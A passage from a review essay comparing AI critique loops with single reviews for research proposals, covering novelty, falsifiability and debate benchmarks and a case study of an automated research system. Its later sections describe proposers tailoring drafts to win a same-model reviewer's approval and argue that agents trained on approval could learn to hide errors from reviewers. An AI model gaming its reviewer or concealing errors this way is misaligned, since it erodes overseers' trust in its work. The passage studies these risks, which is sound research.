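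| Model | Stable wins | Stable losses | Order-sensitive pairs | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 424 | 49 | 127 | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 347 | 119 | 134 | 77.5% |
| GLM-5 | 118 | 343 | 139 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61 | 439 | 100 | 21.4% |

A second judge model from an unrelated family produced the same ranking. Even if every order-sensitive pair had gone to the lower-ranked model, the top two would have stayed above the bottom two.

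The human judges, three senior computer-science undergraduates, compared 90 pairs from 20 of the tasks. Gemini's verdict was stable on 60 of those pairs. A majority of the students favoured one proposal in 39 of the 60, and agreed with Gemini on 34. But the students often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their verdicts give the ranking only modest support.

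### Does Lit2Test measure proposers or critics?

Lit2Test's ranking mainly measures how well a proposer designs a small, decisive test and reveals little about falsifiability. When Gemini scored separate qualities on 90 of the pairs, in both orders, the two proposals tied on falsifiability in 147 of 180 judgements, and falsifiability alone decided only one. Nearly every proposal supplied an adequate refuting result, as instructed, so Lit2Test doesn't show whether the models would have supplied one unprompted.

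A smaller experiment within the benchmark tests the judge, Gemini, whose task resembles a critic's. Wang and colleagues took 20 cases and introduced a defect into one field at a time. When the defect was obvious, Gemini always preferred the clean version. When it was subtle, Gemini preferred the clean version in only 54 per cent of comparisons for falsifiability, 55 per cent for use of the literature and 78 per cent for the measure. Harmless rewording always produced a tie, so Gemini was responding to the content.

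As in Tampered ML, judging a proposal on its own would probably be harder. But two validators agreed only 66 per cent of the time on which quality a subtle defect damaged, so some of the planted defects may not have harmed falsifiability.

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the field that states the refuting result. The judge did not consistently prefer a proposal with this field to the same proposal without it, and they conclude that the field makes a proposal easier to audit but not better. Perhaps a reader can often infer the refuting result from the rest of the plan. But the finding also fits Litvak's, in which the planted errors that every system missed were omissions.

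### When a failed prediction leaves the question open

A proposal can name a refuting result and still produce a null that is hard to interpret. In the fine-tuning proposal, the proposer could write that "no significant difference between the groups" would refute the hypothesis. That would fill the field, but with 20 models per group, the experiment would probably find no significant difference even if the expected effect is real. None of Lit2Test's six fields requires a power calculation, and its preference for small tests could favor an underpowered design. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated research ideas, sets a stricter standard. Its scoring guide gives a clear procedure with basic controls 4 out of 5 for verifiability and reserves 5 for plans that can also distinguish alternative explanations and support falsification.

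*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows how often a failed prediction is uninformative. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers. Each proposal stated a hypothesis and a threshold that the result should pass. Other AI agents then ran nearly all the experiments, and three AI reviewers judged how the evidence bore on each hypothesis. Among the sound experiments that missed their threshold, only half gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

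The choice of threshold also affected whether proposals passed. Four proposals tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth required 8 and failed, although the reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Models assigned all of these labels, and two of those models had also proposed experiments. Kanke did not test whether a critic could have predicted which failures would be uninformative.

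### Judging novelty when the earlier papers are supplied

To detect overlap with earlier work, a critic has to find the relevant papers and then recognise that they contain the same idea. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) presents RINoBench, a benchmark that tests only the second step. It has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, each with the titles and abstracts of about 25 works that the original paper cited. The labels come from the ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose ratings differed by no more than one point, and converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

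None of the seven models tested identified any of the 15 test ideas labelled "not novel". The models mostly answered 3 or 4 on the five-level scale. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, a score that gives all five levels equal weight and rewards finding the cases at each level without mislabelling others. It scored 17.2 out of 100, lower than the score of about 18.5 expected from choosing levels at random. Its ratings were wrong by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.86 for answering 3 every time.

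The written comments were much better. GPT-5's comments covered about 90 per cent of the reviewers' points about what was already known. Fewer than 1 per cent of the points GPT-5 made about earlier work lacked support in the supplied papers, so it invented few overlaps, though a supported point can still be unimportant. A proposer would learn more from the comments than from the score, as with GPT-5.4's verdict on FreeLM.

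Newer models have the same problem. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six models on the benchmark, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the best scored 17.1. A simple classifier, trained to predict the novelty level from the internal state of open models at the end of their reasoning, raised the score to as much as 25.2. Some useful information may therefore be lost between the reasoning and the rating, although the classifier could also learn from labelled examples how often reviewers use each level.

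AI judges may be especially generous to ideas written by other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model-written research questions with questions reconstructed from 746 published papers. The AI judges found the model-written questions more novel, but experts preferred the questions from the papers and considered many of the model-written ones too narrow or too close to a single source. The scoring somewhat favoured the models, because it set the best of five generated questions against one from the paper.

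### How a critic searches for overlap

When nobody supplies the earlier papers, the critic has to find them. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, describe the steps in a system that Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto built to generate research proposals:

1. A language model reads the proposal and writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers.
2. It uses the results to write another query, and repeats this until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times.
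3. It scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
4. It compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any is substantially the same.

If an earlier paper titled "Honesty drift after persuasion tuning" had already reported experiment 1 of the fine-tuning proposal, a search for "sales scripts" and "deception" could easily miss it. The later steps consider only papers the search found, so the system would then pass the proposal even if its model would have recognised the paper at once.

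Gupta and Pruthi found a real case among the proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The proposal described a "resonance graph" where an earlier paper had used a "weighted adjacency matrix", and every part of its method matched a part of that paper. The earlier paper's authors confirmed the match.

This was one of 50 AI-written documents in which 13 experts in the relevant fields looked for unacknowledged overlap. They were told to presume plagiarism and search for the source. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers whose work had allegedly been copied to check the claims. These researchers confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) copied a method or borrowed a significant part of one. Including the claims for which the researchers could not be reached, the total is 18 (36 per cent). The documents that experts rated as direct copies had all passed an automatic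 check like the one above.

The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the overlap score by two points or more. The experts did not examine human-written proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show that AI proposers copy more than people do.

In a controlled test, Gupta and Pruthi measured separately how well models find a copied paper and how well they recognise the copying. GPT-4o wrote disguised copies of 480 papers. When given the source paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each identified the copying about 89 per cent of the time. When they had to search for the source, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 51 per cent of the copies and GPT-4o 69 per cent, so most of the misses came from the search. The academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker Turnitin found none of the 36 copies they received. Every proposal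 in the test was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms.

A literature search can miss earlier work even when that work uses the same term. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. The system also queries Semantic Scholar up to ten times. They gave it two of their own ideas for reducing the energy use of recommendation software, and it generated ten more. It labelled all 12 novel, but they identified at least four as already known. One of the four was "e-fold cross-validation", and Semantic Scholar listed papers that used that exact term.

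The system therefore missed every known idea that Beel and colleagues named. It raised no false alarms because it rejected nothing. The test covered only 12 ideas from one narrow topic, and the researchers judged them themselves, so it can't establish a general error rate.

### Catching copies without rejecting new ideas

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit that measures how often checks pass copied proposals and how often they reject new ones. A model disguised each of 95 recent papers as a proposal in four ways, producing 380 proposals. A check should reject these if the source paper is in the collection it searches, and pass them once the researchers remove that paper. It should also pass 400 AI-generated ideas that were not in the collection but that later papers partly carried out. Every check that needed a language model used Claude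 Sonnet 4.6 for its final judgement.

| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected | Rejected after the source was removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| Si and colleagues' system | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw (word matching) | 22% | 0% | 0% |
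| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ClaimNov (the researchers' own) | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

The system of Si and colleagues rejected every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else, so this result doesn't show that it can recognise copies. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of The AI Scientist had no pass mark or final verdict of their own, so their rows partly reflect the rules that Liu and colleagues added.

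The results look very different from those of the earlier studies. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the check in Si and colleagues' system originally removed only about 1 per cent of proposals, and The AI Scientist had approved all 12 ideas in its earlier evaluation. The audit used a newer model and replaced open search with small collections of closely related papers, with no more than 20 for the disguised papers and up to 400 for the other ideas. The source paper was therefore easy to find, and there was nearly always a similar paper on which to base an objection. A check that catches 97 per cent of copies in a collection of 20 papers will probably catch fewer in a search of the whole literature.

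ClaimNov breaks a proposal into one to four claims, finds the closest earlier claims for each, and rates from 1 to 5 how fully they cover it. A stronger model then uses all this evidence to reach a verdict. When that model saw only the nearest abstracts, the share of later-published ideas it rejected rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent. When one covered central claim was enough for rejection, the share rose to 56.8 per cent. A veto like MECA's therefore works badly when applied to the novelty of single claims, because most good proposals contain something old.

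Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 new ideas to which they had added one contribution from an earlier paper. ClaimNov passed 91 and CoI-Agent 76. But ClaimNov named the right earlier paper for only 25 of the 100, so proposers would often not learn which part of their plan was already known.

### No direct test of internal redundancy

Internal redundancy depends on how a plan's experiments relate to one another, so a literature search cannot reveal it. No benchmark appears to measure directly whether a critic detects it.

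Si and colleagues' system filters duplicates from its own ideas by measuring how similar their texts are in meaning and dropping near-copies, which reduces about 4,000 ideas to 200. The filter would not help with the fine-tuning proposal, where experiments 1 and 2 read quite differently.

In Kanke's study, every proposer wrote five experiments, but the judges compared each with published work and not with the other four. Six models also listed follow-up experiments to each paper, as a check for obvious ideas. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 44 per cent matched something on these lists. The share was about the same for single agents and for teams with a critic, but the critic had no search tool and was reviewing validity and feasibility. A literature search would rarely catch such duplication anyway, because the competing experiments are not yet published.

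*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a benchmark that scores whole experimental plans against those of 300 published papers. It gives separate marks for the main experiments, ablations (which remove part of a method to see what it contributes), further analyses, datasets, comparison methods and measures. It has no mark for redundancy, though a proposer who wants a complete plan may well add experiments that contribute little.

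Researchers could build the missing benchmark much as Tampered ML was built, by taking plans that run a dependent test only after the main experiment succeeds and making copies that run both regardless. A good critic would object to the copies and recommend the original order. The benchmark would also need plans in which a test only appears dependent, such as the mechanism experiment in which legal disclaimers cancel the total effect, because otherwise a critic could get full marks by objecting to the second test in every plan.

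## Experiments comparing critique loops with a single review

A critique loop takes more compute than a single review, so it is worth using only if it finds more faults or leads to better proposals. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect these gains, that a model tends to confirm its own hypotheses. The paper's system therefore includes a "Contrarian" agent that looks for weaknesses in a hypothesis before any experiment runs.

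Loops also use many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A single reviewer might do as well with the same number of tokens, for example by checking its own criticisms. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tokens and have someone outside the loop judge the results, but few experiments do both. Most experiments use finished papers or mathematics problems, and none separately measures whether critics detect redundancy, circularity or untestable nulls.

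### Authors rank reports on their own papers

The clearest comparison with human judges favours the single review. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compares a single pass by a frontier model with two tools that Havranek and Irsova built, mad-research and paper-workshop, in which several agents debate a paper. They expected both tools to beat the single pass. Their preregistered experiment used 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Each paper's authors ranked three AI reports by how useful they were for improving the paper, without knowing which method had produced which report.

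The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 places above mad-research (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author gave a full ranking from 1 to 3, the average ranks were about 1.6 for the single pass and 2.2 for each debate tool. Random ranking would give an average of 2 for all three. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so the single pass did not rank higher because it used more tokens.

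All the reports had to follow the same template and be about the same length, which stopped the authors from favouring a report just because it was longer, as readers of reviews tend to do. But it also means the experiment can't show which method finds the most problems. If a debate turned up twenty valid criticisms and the single pass ten, both reports would have had room for about the same number.

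What authors find useful may also differ from what is useful in a critique loop. An author with a finished paper may prefer suggestions that are easy to carry out to being told that the central analysis is circular. A proposer can still act on that criticism easily. Havranek and Irsova describe their measure as perceived usefulness for finished papers.

They also asked three AI judges to rank the reports. Gemini, the judge whose model family had written none of them, would have put paper-workshop first. It had no reports from its own family to favour, so using an outside model does not make an AI judge a substitute for the author. The AI judges almost always ranked the journal's referee report last, while authors who remembered that report usually put it first. Several studies that favour loops rely on AI judges, which makes their results less convincing.

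### Research proposals judged by GPT-4

*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compares ten ways of generating research proposals with GPT-4o-mini. In the simplest, the model wrote ideas without critique. In the baseline, it criticised and revised its own ideas once. Other versions used two to four critics in parallel, ran two to four rounds of revision, or gave either the critic or the proposer a specialist role such as "Physics-AI".

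Ueda and colleagues conclude that more diverse critics made the final proposals more feasible. However, GPT-4 rather than a human judged the proposals, picking the better one in each pair, and the published results contain no separate score for feasibility. When proposals from the specialist-critic version competed with those from the baseline, the specialist version supplied 55 per cent of the top ten, where equal quality would give 50 per cent. The top tens for the seven topics contained only 70 proposals in all, so the standard error is about 6 percentage points and the 5-point difference could easily be chance.

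GPT-4's judgments generally did not favour versions with more critics or rounds over a single round of self-critique. Those versions supplied between 41 and 52 per cent of the top proposals. Ueda and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the version without critique, so it is unclear whether even the first round improved quality.

Revision made the ideas less repetitive. A near-duplicate filter like the one in Si and colleagues' system kept 69 per cent of the ideas written without critique, 77 per cent after one self-critique and 86 per cent after four rounds. These figures measure repetition across separate ideas, not among the experiments within one plan.

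### Do more agents find more weaknesses in finished papers?

*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain from using several agents to review finished AI papers. One agent chooses the questions to ask about a paper, and a separate reviewer agent works on each question. Another agent plays the paper's author and disputes the criticisms one by one, for up to three rounds. The system then drops criticisms left with little support and ranks the rest by severity.

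One test of DIAGPaper used reviews in which area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing at a conference, had marked each comment as valid or invalid. The score, F1, is high only if a system finds many of the valid points and makes few others. DIAGPaper scored 50.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o alone scored 46.2. Two earlier multi-agent reviewers, MARG and AgentReview, scored 45.1 and 41.2, so having several agents was not enough to beat one model. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) cites an earlier result in which 29 per cent of MARG's comments were generic, compared with 60 per cent of those from a single GPT-4. Evidently, more specific comments are not necessarily closer to what human reviewers consider valid.

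The disputes with the author agent accounted for most of DIAGPaper's gain. Without them, its score fell to 45.2, slightly below GPT-4o alone. On average, the system kept only about 40 per cent of its initial criticisms. A single model might achieve much of the same improvement by rereading its list and deleting the weak points, but Zou and colleagues did not test one with the same budget. They acknowledge that their system takes longer to run.

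The author agent could also remove correct objections. In one example, a reviewer agent complained that an antibody paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent answered with the paper's justification and experimental results, and the system dropped the complaint. Dropping it may have been right, but in Tampered ML some models accepted a flawed design because they repeated the proposal's own justification for it. If a critic objected to the shared classifier in the fine-tuning proposal, an author agent could reply that the classifier has a good record, and the system would drop a correct objection.

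Three senior doctoral students also checked 50 criticisms that had little overlap with the human reviews, taken from DIAGPaper and four other systems. They considered 89 per cent of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, compared with 71 per cent of GPT-4o's. If each system contributed about ten, the difference is roughly two criticisms. Most of DIAGPaper's errors were excessive demands, such as asking for large-scale experiments outside the paper's scope. A proposer who gave in to such demands could end up with a more redundant plan.

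*LimAgents* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) gives each agent a different task. One collects the limitations that a paper's authors admit, another looks for methodological faults such as low power, and a third writes as a peer reviewer. A final agent merges the lists. The reference list of limitations for each machine-learning paper combined those its authors stated with the conference reviewers' criticisms.

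With GPT-4o mini, the three agents found 57.9 per cent of the reference limitations, compared with 49.4 per cent for a single model. The headline result, 64.9 per cent, came from adding a fourth agent that also read papers citing or cited by the one under review. The single model had no access to those papers, so the additional 7 points may come from the information in them and not from the fourth agent.

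Even the smaller gain may only reflect longer lists. The measure gives credit for every limitation found and has no penalty for false alarms, so three agents that each write a list have an advantage over a single model that did not get three attempts. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times caught no additional planted errors, so the different instructions may matter more than the number of attempts. *LimAgents* can't settle this because it doesn't test a single model with all three sets of instructions and the same number of tokens.

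With the small model Llama 3 8B, adding a feedback round made the agents miss more limitations. Without feedback, the three agents found 66.5 per cent of the reference limitations, compared with 62.0 per cent for a single prompt. When a judge agent criticised their lists and they rewrote them, the figure fell to 53.8 per cent, while the share of their own points that matched the reference rose from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent. Al Azher and colleagues explain that the agents refined the points they already had instead of looking for new ones. A proposer would then have fewer criticisms to deal with, but more of the proposal's real faults would go unmentioned.

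### When a proposer ignores a correct criticism

A loop can also fail after the critic has done its job. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the uptake of critiques on 4,181 competition mathematics problems whose answers an automatic evaluator could check. All the agents used the same open model, gpt-oss-120b. Every method except the single attempt allowed another try after a wrong submission.

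| Method | Solved on first submission | Solved in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Planner, solver and separate reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
| Discussion among three agents | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

These results favour critique loops. Both multi-agent methods solved far more problems on the first submission, before any feedback from the evaluator. They gained almost nothing on the easiest problems and much more on hard ones. But they used about 8 and 13 times as many tokens as the single agent with retries, and the experiment doesn't show how that agent would have done with the same token budget.

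When the separate reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for warnings in the group discussion. Yet the solver changed its answer after only 34 per cent of the reviewer's useful criticisms, while the group did so after 94 per cent. Criticism led to a successful repair 5 per cent of the time with the separate reviewer and 29 per cent of the time in the discussion.

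The rules of the two systems explain part of this difference. The separate review is only advice, so the solver can keep its old answer. In one case the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the system still submitted the earlier one. In the discussion, all three agents must approve an answer before submission, so a single objection can block it. The Virtual Lab's critic has no veto, which makes it closer to the separate reviewer.

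High uptake does harm when criticisms are wrong. When the reviewer challenged a correct answer, the solver kept it 92 per cent of the time, while the discussion group kept it only 71 per cent. By a rough calculation, 100 warnings from the separate reviewer would lead to about 29 justified changes and 1 unjustified one, compared with about 60 and 10 in the discussion. In mathematics, the extra justified changes outweigh the extra unjustified ones because an evaluator can catch the new mistakes. A critique loop has no such evaluator for a revised proposal, so high uptake will do more harm than good if the critic raises mostly false alarms.

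Some loops require the proposer to answer every criticism. Yang and colleagues tried a similar rule, making the solver acknowledge the reviewer's comments, and uptake fell from 34 to 18 per cent. The solver could acknowledge a comment politely without changing its answer. When they instead put the criticism directly in the text the solver was working from, the system solved slightly more problems (86.3 per cent, against 85.2 originally), although uptake was still only 23 per cent. For a research proposal, the lesson is to check the revised plan itself. If the critic asked for 176 models per group and the plan still has 20, the criticism has not been addressed, even if the reply promises more statistical power.

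A smaller repeat with Google's Gemma 3 27B showed the same contrast between precise criticism and uptake, but the methods ranked differently overall. Uptake is therefore only part of what makes a loop work, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that it alone caused the difference in their main experiment.

### Debate can spread errors

Weak criticism can mislead a proposer that acts on it. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) raises this risk and proposes that reviewers discuss a paper before guiding its revision. But discussion can also turn good judgements into bad ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents answer general-knowledge questions and school mathematics problems. The agents then read one another's reasoning and could change their answers over two rounds of debate. The group's answer was the one most of its agents gave.

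Across ten combinations of models and three sets of questions, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them they would score points only for correct answers did not solve the problem.

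The models were small and are now old, and the largest losses came from groups that included the weaker ones. Scores for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study, changed by less than one percentage point on each test. Still, the pattern is a concern for a panel of critics. The critic that notices a hidden circularity may well be the only one, and it could drop the objection during discussion because the others are satisfied. Critics can avoid this by writing their reviews before they see anyone else's.

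Other comparisons on questions with known answers also favour simpler methods. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent strategies, even with more computation. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that agents correcting their own answers in isolation did better than copies of one model debating without guidance. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for discussion, but they used harder problems and required unanimous approval. Research proposals are also hard, but they lack the clear right answers that help agents recognise a good correction.

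### Revising until the critic approves

Some loops use the critic's approval as their measure of success. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for Hubble Space Telescope proposals. A proposer agent writes a draft, a reviewer scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection, and the proposer revises. After one revision, the acceptance rate tripled from about 33 to 99 per cent. The abstract misstates this rise of 66 percentage points as an increase of 66 per cent. A second revision added less than one point.

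The same model, Qwen-2.5-72B, wrote the drafts, criticised them and decided whether to accept them, so the acceptance rate is a circular measure of improvement. The proposer revised its drafts using the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer's next verdict then served as evidence that the revisions had worked. A proposer that followed the comments would raise the acceptance rate whether or not the science improved.

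Another result suggests that the revisions tailored the drafts to the reviewer. In a separate test, a single reviewer accepted 80 per cent of abstracts from proposals that had won time on Hubble. In the loop, which also used one reviewer per round, it accepted 99 per cent of the revised drafts. Either the revised drafts were better than successful proposals by professional astronomers, or the reviewer favoured drafts that followed its own advice. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because it is unclear whether a high score is good. The average fell by 0.99 points after the first revision, which fits a higher acceptance rate only if low scores are good, yet the paper defines improvement as an increase in scores.

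The separate test also compared one reviewer with a panel. Observatories rarely publish rejected proposals, so Wang and colleagues made poor versions of the successful abstracts by deleting and shuffling sentences and replacing exact details with vague ones.

| AstroReview version | Real abstracts accepted | Damaged abstracts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% |
| Two reviewers and a summary review | 80.5% | 48.2% |
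| The same, with a final check of the review | 87.1% | 46.7% |

The full panel approved more of the real abstracts than the single reviewer did, but it also approved more of the damaged ones. Its approval rates for the two groups differed by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 for the single reviewer. The additional agents made the system more lenient but no better at telling good abstracts from bad ones. The 87 per cent accuracy reported in the paper's abstract covers only the real proposals.

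Most of the damage was to the writing, and a proposer can repair vague wording without fixing a faulty design. The full system has stages that check novelty and feasibility, but the researchers skipped them because they had only abstracts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AstroReview can detect overlap with earlier work or proposed observations that cannot answer the research question.

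When the reviewer in the loop did not quote the passage it objected to, the proposer often changed unrelated sections and sometimes spoiled correct text. Wang and colleagues then required an exact quotation with every criticism, and the revisions became more precise.

Repeated review can weaken even a strict critic if the loop ignores earlier rejections, because a flawed proposal gets several chances to pass. With the strict prompt in SoundnessBench, the average model approved 19.9 per cent of flawed proposals and 36.2 per cent of sound ones. If a proposer reworded each rejected proposal without changing its design and submitted it up to five times, and each verdict were independent, the critic would eventually approve 67 per cent of the flawed proposals and 89 per cent of the sound ones. If 40 of 100 proposals were flawed, the flawed share of those approved would rise from 27 to 33 per cent.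 Real verdicts on the same design are not independent, so the effect would usually be smaller.

Researchers could measure improvement without this circularity by giving the first and last drafts, unlabelled and in random order, to experts who have not seen the critic's comments. They could also plant a flaw in the first draft and check whether it is still there when the critic approves the final draft.

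### The errors that remain after review

A critic that finds only some kinds of fault will miss the others. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this point for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Their argument mainly concerns human reviewers, and tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If developers train AI agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people. The remaining errors are the ones people are least likely to notice, so further review by similar people will tend to miss them too.

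A critique loop can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose 100 proposals contain 80 missing controls and 20 circular designs. The critic catches 90 per cent of the missing controls and 10 per cent of the circular designs, and the proposer repairs everything the critic finds. After one round, 8 missing controls and 18 circular designs remain. The number of faults has dropped from 100 to 26, but circular designs now make up 69 per cent of them, up from 20 per cent. If the critic misses the same faults every time, more rounds won't help, and the repaired proposals may look more trustworthy than they are.

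In this example, the review still helps, because it removes 74 faults and adds none. The outcome is less certain if developers also train the proposer to win the critic's approval. The proposer could then learn to describe circular designs in ways the critic accepts, which would make those designs harder to detect. Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human work. They base this on argument rather than measurement, and the argument is weaker in fields where later experiments quickly expose mistakes.

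A second critic helps if it catches flaws that the first one misses. In the example, a second critic that detects half of the circular designs, independently of the first, would reduce the remaining 18 to 9. This can happen with real models, since the systems in Litvak's test on finished papers missed different errors. However, those systems did not have to agree on a verdict or decide which criticisms were false alarms.

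A critic from another company may not be very independent. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compared how several models ranked AI-generated papers. Gemini's and Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.907, while GPT-5.4 agreed only weakly or moderately with the others. Adding Claude to a loop that already uses Gemini might therefore change few decisions. Agreement doesn't prove that two critics share a blind spot, because both may be right, and a critic that disagrees may be wrong. Researchers could test for shared blind spots more directly by planting flaws and counting how many both critics miss.

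Outside reviewers can show when a loop's own critic is too generous. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the critic inside the loop gave the papers full marks (5.0) for verifiability, while two outside models gave averages of 4.3 and 2.8. Part of the difference may be justified, because the inside critic had access to the experimental records and had read earlier drafts.

Critics built on different models can still share mistakes, because the models learn from much of the same literature, including any faulty practices common in it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents may also make mistakes unlike those of people, which human reviewers would not think to look for. They suggest adversarial review as one way to improve human judgement but expect it to be insufficient on the hardest tasks.

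They also consider breaking a difficult judgement into smaller questions that are easier to check. This works better for some design faults than for others. A critic can calculate power, or run the planned analysis on random data, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the proposal sounds convincing. Deciding whether a second experiment is worth running still takes judgement, and critics with the same training may all get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such review methods by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them.

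## What critics caught and missed in running research systems

Critics in working research systems deal with faults that nobody planted. Some developers publish the critics' objections and what happened next, including cases in which a critic stopped a redundant or circular experiment before it ran.

The fullest record is *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, by Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan. It describes a system that chooses its own research question, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper. The instructions specify only that the research should apply new technology to a societal problem. After 13 development runs, Fujimura froze the system and reported five consecutive runs, whatever their results.

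### Six checks and a single critique

The research agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes about 15 candidate questions and applies six checks to each:

1. The study must need the new technology, which would otherwise be decoration.
2. Nobody has already applied the technology, or an existing method, to the same problem.
3. The main result must not follow from definitions or from how the data are produced.
4. Public data must exist for checking any judgement that an AI makes in the study.
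5. The system must be able to use the technology or its published outputs.
6. Every possible answer must change somebody's decision, and the agent must say how.

The agent must revise or drop a candidate that fails any of checks 1 to 4. Failing check 5 or 6 rules a candidate out immediately. The third check tests for circular designs. The sixth should catch some experiments with uninformative nulls, because a null is one of the possible answers and so has to change a decision. None of the six checks covers statistical power or redundancy between experiments in the same plan.

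Fujimura included the third check because reviewers in the development runs had raised that fault first more often than any other. The agent applies the checks to its own ideas, and nothing enforces them. It discarded some candidates whose result followed from the definition of a threshold, but in one run it kept a question even though it had written in its notes that the mathematics did not need the new technology.

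The agent then sends its five best candidates to a critic, GPT-6 Astra. The critic receives the questions, outlines of the methods and the closest earlier work, but not the agent's scores or its favourite. It replies once, at a cost of about two dollars, and the agent decides which points to adopt. After the first draft of the paper, a reviewer (Claude Opus 5.5) reruns the calculations from the study's records and writes a report. The critic and the research agent are both GPT-6 models, so the reviewer is probably more independent than the critic.

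| Run | Subject | Critic's points | Adopted at least in part | Points on the chosen question | Reviewer's later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Changes in tree cover | 26 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| 015 | Forecasts of high temperatures | 26 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| 016 | Diversity of Swiss crops | 23 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| 017 | Mapping small wetlands | 23 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| 018 | Matching similar wetlands | 21 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
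| Total | | 119 | 89 | 35 | 40 |

The agent reported adopting 75 per cent of the critic's points at least in part. *Precise but Uncoupled* found a much lower uptake, 34 per cent, for its separate reviewer, but it measured whether the answer changed, whereas the agent here classified its own responses. Most of the points concerned candidates that the agent later dropped.

In every run, the critique changed what the chosen study compared or measured, but never which question the agent chose. This is partly because the instructions forbid the agent to adopt or reject a candidate based on the critic's rankings or suggested topics.

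### Faults that came back after the critique

The research question in run 015 was how much published forecasts reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature threshold together. Forecasts often give only each place's separate chance of passing it. If two towns each have a 30 per cent chance of extreme heat, the chance that at least one of them gets it is between 30 and 60 per cent. Any further fact can only narrow that range or leave it unchanged. If the forecast also gives a 20 per cent chance that both towns will have extreme heat, the chance that at least one will is exactly 40 per cent.

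The critic pointed out that this narrowing follows from the mathematics and so is not a finding. The agent agreed and compared the bounds with the exact distribution of the number of hot places. The comparison shows how much information the published summaries leave out, an amount that does depend on the data.

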